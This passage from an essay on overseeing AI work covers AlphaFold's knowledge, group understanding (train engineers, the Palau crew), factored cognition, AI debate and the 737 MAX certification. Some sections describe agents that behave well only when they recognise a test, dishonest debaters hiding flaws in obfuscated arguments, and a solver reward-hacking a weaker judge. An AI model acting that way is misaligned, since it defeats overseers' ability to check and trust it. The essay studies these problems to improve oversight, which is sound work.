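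The network was reliable by most technical standards. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no good reason to believe that anyone was a criminal on the basis of facial features, however accurately the network sorted the photographs. He therefore wants evidence of how well the system performs technically, whether it draws on sound scientific practice, and whether the relevant scientific communities accept it after scrutiny. This is a sensible repair, but it again depends on people who understand enough about crime and faces to see that a high score does not support the conclusion, even if they do not understand the network.

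### Knowledge that no human has

Laboratories had measured about 170,000 protein structures by 2020. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million, over a thousand for each measured structure, and scientists use most of them without testing them individually. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), Zakharova asks whether these predictions are scientific knowledge. She thinks computational reliabilism cannot answer this, because biologists have neither a measurement nor a general theory of folding to check a new prediction against.

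Her answer starts from three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true. The first is that AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge. The second is that an untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge. The third is that nothing can be scientific knowledge if no human can access it. To support the second claim, she notes that scientists can know that paracetamol reduces fever without knowing how, but cannot know from its success rate that it will work in a particular case.

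Zakharova gives up the claim about human access. She draws on Alexander Bird, a philosopher who holds that science can know something that no individual scientist knows. For Bird, a result counts as scientific knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, comes from a system with ways of filtering out falsehoods, and can be used by others in further work or decisions. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions meet these conditions, and so does whatever principle of folding the network has learned. Science would then know the principle even though no human does. *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, by Song, similarly attributes the reliability of AlphaFold's predictions to their place among other scientific products and communities.

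The argument assumes that AlphaFold has learned a principle of folding, but Zakharova acknowledges that it might instead use shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024) argues more optimistically that AlphaFold2 would be unlikely to succeed so often unless it accurately represented important features of proteins.

Oversight depends more on whether anyone can notice a wrong prediction than on whether science "knows" the principle. A principle that people cannot extract from a network does not help them notice errors. If a drug fails to bind to a protein, a chemist can suspect the predicted shape and have a laboratory measure it. Bird's filter against falsehood works here because biologists can always check the prediction against the protein itself.

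### Institutions as the source of trust

An institution may be able to answer for an opaque system when no individual can. Peters proposes that independent bodies audit AI models, and that developers and scientists agree on rules for documenting how they designed and tested them. He thinks science introduced its own checks because human minds are opaque. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about governments. Bureaucracies are opaque, and since the eighteenth century officials have managed this by recruiting specialists and setting up institutions to monitor and audit the work.

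These precedents show that people can manage considerable opacity, but auditors need something to check against. A tax inspector can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements, and a safety inspector can put a test load on a bridge. The institutions can also be opaque. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* describes patients and others who cannot see how a large, specialised organisation such as Britain's National Health Service got from the data to a decision. A patient who hears that an institution has approved a medical AI may then be unable to see how either the institution or the AI reaches its decisions.

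### When there is no answer key

Suppose an AI system advises the health ministry to vaccinate schoolchildren first and predicts that this will save 1,000 more lives than starting with the oldest people. If the ministry follows the advice, it can count the deaths that occur, but not those that would have occurred under the other plan. It can therefore never check the prediction the way biologists can check one about a protein.

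The number of cases matters too. If a system makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen proteins, biologists can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about 1% of similar proteins wrong. But a ministry may plan only one such vaccination programme in a generation, and the next virus may spread differently.

The ministry could test parts of the advice. It could compare the AI's monthly forecasts of infections with what happens, or try both plans in randomly chosen districts before deciding for the whole country. It could also check whether different models agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into larger groups. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the simulation with larger groups showed 5% to 10% more of the population affected. But the researchers had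 given both simulations the same starting conditions, so agreement could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

Durán and Formanek themselves rely on experts where good data are scarce. In climate science, they say, scientists justify some simulations largely through expert knowledge because they have too few measurements to compare the results with. Policymakers often lack good data too, and they also face choices that no measurement could settle, such as how to weigh the lives of old people against the schooling of children. Koskinen's demand for someone who can explain and defend the judgments involved seems reasonable for policy, though excessive for a protein structure.

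A safety argument is harder still to test by its results. Suppose an AI system argues that a new model is safe to release, and the developer releases it. If the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, that chance is about 99%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help anyone tell a model from one that is ten times safer.

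People would have to examine the argument instead. They may be able to test some steps. If the argument depends on a monitoring system catching 99% of harmful actions, testers can plant harmful actions and count how many the system catches. If a step is purely mathematical, software may be able to check a proof of it. Someone must still judge whether the planted actions resemble the ones that matter, and whether any danger is missing from the argument. That requires understanding a good deal about the model and how people will use it.

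This assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and nothing in the sequence reveals whether a laboratory has already measured that shape. An AI agent working in an office or a laboratory has far more information about its situation. If it can recognise a test, it may behave well during the test and differently at other times.

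More tests of the same kind would not expose an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is like this. It would pass every test, but so would a well-behaved agent, so passing is no evidence either way and the chance is still 10% after 1,000 passes. Durán and Formanek expect a process that is reliable in one situation to be reliable in similar ones, but this agent's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, so it would not carry over to real tasks.

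Car regulators faced this problem with a much simpler machine. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They did not need to understand the software, because they could measure the exhaust directly. Overseers could likewise watch an AI agent during real work, or make tests that it cannot distinguish from real work. But they would still need to recognise bad conduct, and recognising it in a policy or a safety argument again takes people who understand the subject.

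## Whether a group can understand what none of its members does

A policy or a safety argument may be too large for any one person to understand. Hardwig suggested that a group can know what none of its members knows. Understanding seems harder to share than knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether a group can understand more than its members do.

### What understanding adds to knowledge

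Suppose three engineers look after a new train that keeps losing power at stations on cold mornings. The heating engineer knows that the heaters draw 70 amps at full power from circuit C, where a safety switch cuts the power if the current goes above 100 amps. The door engineer knows that the door motors draw 40 amps from circuit C for a few seconds whenever the doors open. The brake engineer knows that the brakes have their own circuit. Each engineer tests their own equipment and finds nothing wrong, because 70 and 40 are both below 100. But when the doors open while the heaters are at full power, together they draw 110 amps and the switch cuts the power.

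A passenger who hears that "the circuit was overloaded" knows why the train stopped. Someone who understands the failure can also say what would happen if something changed. With the heaters at half power, the total would be 75 amps and the train would keep running. Heaters that drew 65 amps instead of 70 would not help, because the total of 105 amps would still overload the circuit.

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) lists three things that understanding requires on most accounts. A person must have in mind both the fact and the reasons for it, be right, and grasp how the reasons support the fact. Grasping is the most disputed of the three. The philosopher Alison Hills treats it as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Understanding also comes in degrees, so the heating engineer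 may understand the failure better than the passenger but less well than the train's designer.

*Collective Understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) argues that understanding consists entirely of abilities such as explaining, predicting and answering new questions. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide, because overconfident people have it too. A private mental picture cannot be the test either, because then only Euclid could have told whether he understood geometry. Someone who has only memorised the answers will fail when the questions change. If Delarivière is right, a group that has these abilities understands. But if understanding also requires a single mind that sees how everything fits together, a group can understand only when one of its members does.

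### The crew of the *Palau*

Philosophers often discuss a real case from *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors navigated a US Navy ship that he called the *Palau*. Near land, the crew worked out the ship's position from landmarks. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted a landmark and read off its direction. Another sailor wrote down the readings, and another drew them as lines on a chart. One reading shows only that the ship is somewhere along a line, but two lines cross at a point. A third line is a check, because if the three don't nearly meet, somebody has made a mistake.

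The *Palau* broke down on its way into harbour, but the crew anchored it safely. The breakdown also disabled the main compass, so the sailors had to work out each direction by adding several numbers by hand. They settled into a way of dividing the arithmetic among themselves that nobody had planned. Hutchins praised the navigator but concluded that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, could have controlled the ship alone.

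Boyd sees cases like this as a reason to take group understanding seriously. The crew did something that requires a great deal of knowledge, and no one sailor had all of it. People also treat groups as experts, for example when they ask a laboratory why a drug works. Boyd accepts that none of this proves that groups understand anything, since people may just be referring loosely to the members.

Hiller and Randall, in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, go further and say that the crew knew where the ship was although no sailor did. That seems too strong, because whoever drew the lines on the chart could see where they crossed. The sailor at the chart could not also have taken the readings, but the crew had a place where all the readings came together, and the three engineers have no such place.

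### When most of the members understand

On the account Boyd calls *deflationary*, a group understands something when all or most of its members do. Before the three engineers talk, none of them understands why the train stops, so the group doesn't either. Once they have compared figures and worked out the total, all three understand why, and so does the group.

Boyd first objects that members can understand the same thing on different bases. He imagines two historians of Rome, Celine, who thinks that barbarian invasions brought the empire down, and Tamika, who thinks that corruption did. In the example, either cause would have been enough, so each historian is partly right and understands the fall of Rome to some degree. But together they cannot give a student an agreed explanation or say what other empires should learn from it. Boyd concludes that the group does not understand the fall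 of Rome, even though both its members do.

Counting up the members' beliefs causes another problem. Suppose the engineers hold a muddled first meeting and come away with these views:

| | Do the heaters contribute? | Do the doors contribute? | Do both contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Door engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Brake engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

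The group has the right explanation if it believes whatever a majority believes about each cause separately, but not if it believes only explanations that a majority accepts as a whole. Boyd allows that there may be a reason to prefer one method, but says that defenders of the deflationary account still have to find it. A committee that votes on each cause separately could publish an explanation that only one member believes, and the others would struggle to defend it.

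### Who does the grasping?

On Boyd's *inflationary* account, whether a group understands does not depend solely on whether its members do. This avoids the counting problem but raises what he calls the problem of *distributed grasping*. Different people can easily know different facts, as when one engineer knows the figure 70 and another the figure 40. But grasping means seeing how the facts are connected. If no engineer sees that the two figures add up to more than 100, it is hard to say what it would mean for the group to see it.

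Boyd's solution starts from physical grasping. A man has fallen into a fast river, and four friends on the bank pull him out with a rope. None of them could have held the rope alone, but together they could hold it, pull it and steer him around rocks. Boyd proposes that a group grasps a fact and the reasons for it when both are represented somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another, recognising that they are working towards a shared goal that none of them could reach alone.

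Boyd illustrates this with two garages whose mechanics are equally skilled. At Dependable Autobody, specialists in engines, brakes and wheel alignment inspect each car in turn and trust one another's work. At Dysfunctional Autobody, the mechanics distrust one another, work in isolation and keep rechecking one another's work. A car arrives with an odd noise that the brakes and the alignment cause together. Both garages stop the noise, but he thinks only the first could explain it, because its mechanics talk to one another.

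The reliance must be mutual. If one student does a whole group project, that student understands the subject but the group does not. Boyd would presumably say the same of three engineers who passed the problem to an AI system and accepted its diagnosis. In a large laboratory, it is enough for members to rely on their own teams and for the teams to rely on one another.

This account plausibly describes the engineers after they talk, especially if some of the explanation stays divided between them. The door engineer may know why the motors need 40 amps, and the heating engineer may know that the heaters can pause for ten seconds without passengers noticing. They could then agree to pause the heaters whenever the doors open, although neither could have designed the repair alone.

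But the engineers may already trust one another completely and want the same thing before they talk. Each reports that their own part is working, the others believe it, and the train still stops. Their trust even helps to hide the fault, since nobody sees a reason to look at anyone else's figures. Unlike the people in Boyd's first garage, the engineers don't have a habit of comparing what they find. An overseer would often want the rechecking that makes the second garage slow.

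Boyd considers the objection that a group may only *produce* understanding, which some individual then possesses. He replies that no mechanic understands how to repair the whole car, so the group must possess that understanding. But this assumes that somebody or something has to possess all of it, when several people might each have a part.

### A group that disagrees with its members

In *Understanding phenomena*, Malfatti (2022) argues for collective understanding in another way. In her view, people understand something when they reasonably endorse an adequate account of it that they can also follow and use. The account might be a theory, a model or a map. Endorsing an account means treating it as a good guide to the truth, so someone can adopt astrology for an evening to amuse dinner guests without endorsing it.

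Malfatti first imagines a panel of experts who disagree about the nature of COVID-19 and settle on the theory that all of them rank second. The theory turns out to be right, and the panel is committed to it even though none of the experts endorses it. She does not base her argument on this case, because the panel was lucky and another voting method could have produced a different theory.

Malfatti's main example is a group of science teachers who privately deny that people are changing the climate. Their school asks them to answer pupils' questions about it. They study the evidence and agree that, as a group, they will follow the scientific community. Each of them can then explain the theory and say what difference it would make if a pupil cycled to school instead of going by car. She argues that the group understands climate change but its members don't, because only the group endorses the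 theory.

On Delarivière's view, the teachers would understand climate change too, since they can do everything that understanding requires, even though they don't believe what they say. Malfatti also concedes in a note that every teacher understands the theory itself. Her example therefore shows at most that a group's official position can be better than its members' opinions. That can be useful in an institution, but it does not solve the problem of distributed grasping. She suggests that the example could be adapted so that the group can do things no teacher can do alone, which would bring her view close to Boyd's.

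Before the engineers talk, they have no adequate account of the failure that they could endorse, so on Malfatti's view the group does not understand it. If they then write a sound report and commit to it on good evidence, the group understands the failure, even if all three still privately blame the driver.

### When the group is more than a shorthand

Even if a group has the right abilities, saying that it understands may be shorthand for saying that its members do. Delarivière tests this by imagining groups that sit an exam. In one, people chosen at random each add their own answers to the same paper. Some answers are right, but the paper is too jumbled to pass for the work of one mind. In another, the group writes down only what most members agree on. Its paper is coherent, but the members' individual views explain it.

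His third group is a whole planet on which each inhabitant plays the part of one nerve cell in an expert's brain. The planet passes the exam, but the inhabitants' beliefs about the questions don't directly affect the answers. Delarivière says this group would really understand, because its beliefs and aims couldn't be traced in any simple way to those of its members. He calls such properties *emergent*. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar case, with the population of China as the brain, to argue that the idea is absurd. Delarivière thinks it is merely surprising, and asks how the planet differs from the expert in any relevant way.

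By this test, the engineers resemble the first class before they talk. They can answer questions about heaters, doors and brakes, but not about why the train stops. Afterwards they can answer that too, but anyone can trace each figure to the engineer who supplied it, so "the group understands" is still mostly shorthand. Delarivière does not claim that any real group has passed his test. The *Palau*'s crew may have come a little closer, because nobody had planned how they would divide the calculations.

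An overseer might prefer a group that fails this test. If the engineers' explanation turns out to be wrong, they can find out whose figure was mistaken and correct it, but nobody would know whom to ask if a group's conclusions could not be traced to any of its members.

### Several people and no extra mind

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that group problem-solving gives no reason to believe in group minds. He compares it to moving a piano. The sentence "we lifted a piano" can mean either of two things:

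- *Separately:* for each of us, there was a lifting of a piano that this person did.
- *Together:* there was one lifting of a piano, and each of us helped to do it.

The two readings contain the same elements in a different order, and neither includes a group that did some lifting of its own. Ludwig says the same of "we solved the crossword". Even if no member could have solved it alone, the sentence is true if each person deliberately contributed to the solution. He accepts that a group could in principle have a mind of its own, but argues that ordinary teamwork is not evidence of one.

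Ludwig also argues that a group's behaviour can have a useful result without the group solving a problem. People who cross a lawn tend to follow tracks that others have worn, and in the right conditions the tracks form a network of nearly the shortest possible total length. Some researchers describe this as a group solving a hard mathematical problem. Ludwig replies that nobody was trying to solve it, and that whatever paths people made, anyone could pick out some goal the paths happened to achieve.

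In the train example, this means that nobody is working on the combined problem of the doors and the heaters before the engineers talk, because nobody has noticed it. Afterwards three people have solved it, and the group is not a fourth mind that solved it too.

Ludwig's argument weakens Boyd's claim that the group must possess whatever understanding no individual has, but it does not show that every explanation is simple enough for one person to grasp. People who want to oversee a complicated system can accept his view and still divide the understanding among themselves, because they don't need a group mind, only the explanation and the ability to act on it.

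### Putting partial answers together

Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, explains how knowledge can be divided in this way. The account is about knowledge, not understanding, and starts from the idea that a question divides up the possibilities. If Ann and Bob were the only possible guests at a party, the question "who came?" has four possible answers: both, only Ann, only Bob or neither. Someone who saw Ann arrive can rule out "only Bob" and "neither", and someone who knows that Bob stayed at home can rule out "both" and "only Bob". Together they can rule out everything except "only Ann", so the pair has the complete answer although neither person does.

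Most people seem willing to say that a group knows how to do something even when none of its members does. Habgood-Coote cites a survey by Jenkins and colleagues (2014), who asked 116 people about a case in which NASA builds a space shuttle and each specialist knows only one part of the work. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was about 6.5 that the group knew how to build the shuttle, 3.1 that any member knew, and 1.7 that each member knew. This is evidence about how people use the word "know", but not about whether they are right to use it that way.

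Partial answers are not enough on their own. In Habgood-Coote's example, a string quartet wants to play a piece by Mozart from memory. The viola player and the cellist have learnt their parts, and the first violinist has learnt both violin parts. The second violinist has learnt nothing. Every note is in somebody's head, but the quartet cannot perform the piece, because one person cannot play both violin parts at once. Habgood-Coote therefore says that a group knows the answer to a question when three conditions hold:

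- its members know partial answers
- these combine into a complete answer
- because of what the members know, the group is in a position to act on the complete answer

Before the engineers talk, they meet the first condition and perhaps the second. They fail the third because the railway company has no procedure for combining the two figures. The company could meet all three without a conversation if a computer added up the loads on each circuit and delayed the doors whenever the total would exceed 100 amps. After a conversation, the engineers can act on the answer themselves.

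Knowing the answer is still less than understanding it. Hiller and Randall imagine 1,000 people who each memorise a different 1,000 digits of pi, with a sheet of paper that lists the order in which they should recite them. Together they know the first million digits, and they would lose that knowledge if the sheet burned, even if nobody noticed. But they only have to recite their digits in the right order, whereas explaining the train's failure requires somebody to see how one fact bears on another. Habgood-Coote notes that knowing how to do each part of a task is not enough if nobody knows how the parts go together, because that is a further question with its own answer. Nobody has yet asked how the engineers' facts go together.

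### Asking the right question

A group can act on what it is said to understand only if someone asks the right question and the answers can be put together. Hiller and Randall discuss an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which neither happens. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another, who lives next door to the boy, knows that he was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third has seen a boy of that age in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in the next neighbourhood. Nobody connects the three facts. Lackey uses the case against the view that a group knows whatever its members could find out from one another. Hiller and Randall agree that the police do not know where the boy probably is. They argue that the police would know if all three officers had to report to a central system that matched the facts and printed the result, even before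 anyone read it.

Real organisations fail in this way too. At the hearings on the attacks of 11 September 2001, former national security adviser Samuel Berger said that the FBI "didn't know what it did know". Habgood-Coote quotes the remark when discussing reports about the attackers' flight training, which the FBI had not shared internally.

Asking is not enough if the answers aren't comparable. Suppose someone asks both engineers how much current their equipment uses, and the door engineer gives an average for the day. If the motors draw 40 amps for six seconds every four minutes, the average is 1 amp. Adding the heaters' 70 amps gives 71, and the train looks safe. Both engineers answered truthfully, but the heating engineer gave a peak and the door engineer gave an average.

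The members of a group also can't all talk to each other about everything. Three subsystems have only three pairs that might interfere with each other, but a hundred have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Someone, such as a systems engineer at a space agency, has to judge which combinations are worth checking.

This matters for the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research, in which at least one responsible person must understand each key aspect of the work. If auditors listed the heaters, the doors and the brakes as the key aspects of the train, the three engineers would pass even if they had never spoken to one another. They would fail if the auditors also listed what happens when several systems share a circuit. With a new AI system, the auditors may not know in advance which interactions to list, but they could still question the specialists together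 about situations that involve more than one specialty. An auditor who asked all three engineers what happens when the doors open on a freezing morning would either learn of the fault or find that nobody could answer.

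## Whether AI work can be divided into parts that specialists can check

An auditor can question three engineers together, but a large plan may have thousands of parts. People who divide such a plan among specialists assume that if each part is judged sound on its own, the whole is sound. The check can fail if a specialist misses a flaw in a part, or if sound parts don't work together.

Suppose an AI system gives a health ministry a vaccination plan in 1,000 parts, and the ministry sends each part to a specialist. Each part has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that its specialist missed. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one undetected flaw is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the specialists would have to reduce the risk in each part to about 1 in 100,000. The parts also form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), and any pair might interact badly.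 If only 1 pair in 100,000 did, the plan would still contain about five bad interactions.

The 63% would be too high if missed flaws tended to occur together, for example because several specialists misread the same data. The number also matters much less if the plan can survive a few mistakes. A national programme can survive one clinic without a freezer, but a wrong figure for the safe dose might ruin it.

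### Factored cognition

AI safety researchers have studied this kind of division as *factored cognition*, the idea that people can do complicated intellectual work by splitting it into small tasks, each done by someone who sees very little of the rest. Factored cognition divides the reasoning itself, whereas Drexler divides work by role, such as proposing and criticising.

It also suggests a way to train AI, which the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then solves a bigger problem by handing parts of it to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Each repetition produces a model that imitates a larger team, although the person never does more than a small share of the work.

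The research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored cognition using people instead of AI. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations as counterevidence. The judges never saw the whole review. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

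Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. When judges worked step by step, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of about 69%. But Ought called the method "brittle". The judges disagreed so much that the result depended on how their answers were combined, and Ought chose the best-scoring rule after seeing the data. Under another rule, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

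Many of the mistakes came from missing evidence. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because no quotation from the review expressed it.

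This was a small experiment with untrained judges, and specialists might do better. But the arguments had only about four steps each and were about a single page of text.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Ought's judges missed flaws that someone who had read the review could see. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described arguments whose flaws even the experts cannot find. They were studying AI debate, in which one debater breaks an answer into subclaims and the other picks one to dispute. The first debater then breaks that subclaim down, and this repeats until they reach a claim small enough for a human judge to check. The judge follows only one path through the argument, so the honest debater has to know which subclaim to dispute.

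This can go wrong in a debate about whether a large number is prime. Computers can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but finding its factors may be impractical. Suppose the number is the product of two different primes, so exactly one of them is below its square root. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater guesses a range each round, and the dishonest one divides it into ten again, the chance that the chosen range still contains the factor after six rounds is one in a million.

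Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to spot this particular trick, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They were more worried by debates about physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Debaters defending wrong answers could build similar arguments in ordinary language. They would argue for a subclaim that sounded reasonable and supported their answer, but had only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer was wrong, and then repeat the process. After ten independent subclaims, the chance that all are true is only 1 in 1,024, but the debater need not know which are false. The honest opponent could be sure that the conclusion was wrong and still have no better way to find the mistake than checking every step.

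Judges cannot solve the problem by rejecting all long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Some of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step. If all 60 steps of an argument have to be right, and a judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge can be only about 55% sure of the whole argument.

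The arguments are so long partly because experts rely on concepts and instincts that took them years to acquire, and a layperson needs every one of them spelled out. Similarly, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI's own reasoning can be short even when a version that people could judge is too long for the AI to write. Specialists can accept bigger steps than laypeople, which shortens the argument, but an AI may use concepts that no human has mastered.

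Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's figure is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last round.

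In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, and the judge can immediately check whether the claim is true. The prover gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it gains nothing, because it cannot locate the flaw either.

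Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in the full game, an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum expected reward, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot easily change the conclusion. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power than the prover. The computing power the estimator needs may grow steeply with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round must have few subclaims.

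Stability is the most demanding of these conditions. Suppose an AI falsely claims that most of the 99 published studies of a drug support using it. If it says that 66 do, it must have misreported at least 17 of them, so checking one of the 66 at random has at least about a 26% chance of catching the lie. If it says that only 50 do, misreporting a single study is enough to create a false majority, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding that study.

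The rules therefore protect people from false arguments but also reject some true ones. If a plan is good but the AI can defend it only with a delicate argument, the AI will lose. The guarantee against dishonesty also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one may be wrong. An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

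In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to averages. The second debater can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the first debater then loses. If the second debater doesn't object, they pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1 in 4 in each round, a three-round debate catches a lie at least 1 time in 64. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability, and a person would answer one question at the end of each. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would mean judging 970,299 claims.

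Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. If all 1,000 parts in the ministry's plan have to be right, checking one at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single flaw, and no rules for debate will provide a shortcut. A single flaw can also ruin a formal mathematical proof, but software can check every step of the proof.

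### Tests with AI models

These theorems assume that debaters play well, but training may not produce debaters that do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Training barely changed the prover, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but say that small models and short debates probably contributed to it. They do not consider it a refutation, and they did not test whether the method catches hidden flaws.

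Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler kind of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

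In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Their result is good evidence that criticism can help a weaker judge. But the critic saw the whole solution, and nobody broke it into subclaims, so the experiment provides little evidence about flaws hidden in a very large argument.

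### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has divided designs among specialists for decades, usually with excellent results. Airliners worldwide had recently averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot action. The German broadcaster DW reported that investigators suspected a single faulty sensor had falsely signaled to MCAS that the aircraft was about to stall.

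The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how Boeing and the FAA had divided the work:

| Group | Its job | What it knew about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Design MCAS and assess its safety | They knew how it worked, but did not consistently update the safety assessments when it changed |
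| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Approve much of the aircraft on the regulator's behalf | They worked inside Boeing, and there were signs that some were under undue pressure |
| The FAA office overseeing Boeing | Supervise those staff and decide what the FAA had not delegated | Too little to judge independently whether Boeing was checking MCAS properly |
| The FAA board for pilot training | Decide what pilots needed to learn | It was not fully aware of MCAS, because the draft pilots' manual no longer described it |

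Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It then adapted the software to work at low speed as well, which made a fairly mild system much more aggressive. The change affected the safety assessment, the pilots' workload and their training, which different people were responsible for.

None of the documents Boeing gave the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The information was spread across so many of them that JATR found it hard to tell whether the design met all the requirements. The rules for modified aircraft made this gap easier to miss. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and for a new version the manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure. It worked for separate changes, but not for their cumulative effects or for how systems and people interact.

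Dividing the work was only one cause. The FAA office also had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. Better staffing and up-to-date documents might have exposed the danger without anyone understanding the whole aircraft. Somebody had to connect the facts that MCAS had become more powerful, that one bad sensor could set it off, and that pilots might not know it existed.

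Several organisations can also approve a safety argument that none of them has properly examined. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that BAE Systems' safety case for the aircraft had missed the key dangers. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted it, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without checking it properly.

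### People who check the joins

Systems engineers have a good reply to all this, which is to make someone responsible for the connections between parts. JATR's members recommended that regulators require manufacturers to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, its pilots and its maintenance crews. They also wanted manufacturers to have safety teams independent of the designers, with enough authority to influence the design.

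Like a space agency's systems engineers, such a team doesn't need to understand every part in depth, but it has to be told about changes. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would act immediately to correct the forces on their controls. When MCAS became more powerful, an engineer responsible for that assumption would have had reason to ask whether pilots could still do this and whether anyone had told them about the system.

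Dividing the work for specialists to check is harder when AI designs the whole. Human teams have to agree on what they need from one another, and systems engineers can use those agreements to find where the parts connect. An AI system that designs everything may leave no such record. People could require it to deliver the design in parts and list what each part assumes about the rest. But the AI would choose the parts and write the list, much as the dishonest debater chooses the subclaims, and the list might omit a connection that matters.

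Engineers could test the list, for example by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulation of the aircraft and checking whether anything responds that the list does not mention. A computer could run this test for all 1,000 parts and perhaps for all 499,500 pairs of parts. Someone would still have to decide which responses are dangerous and whether the simulated pilots behave like real ones.

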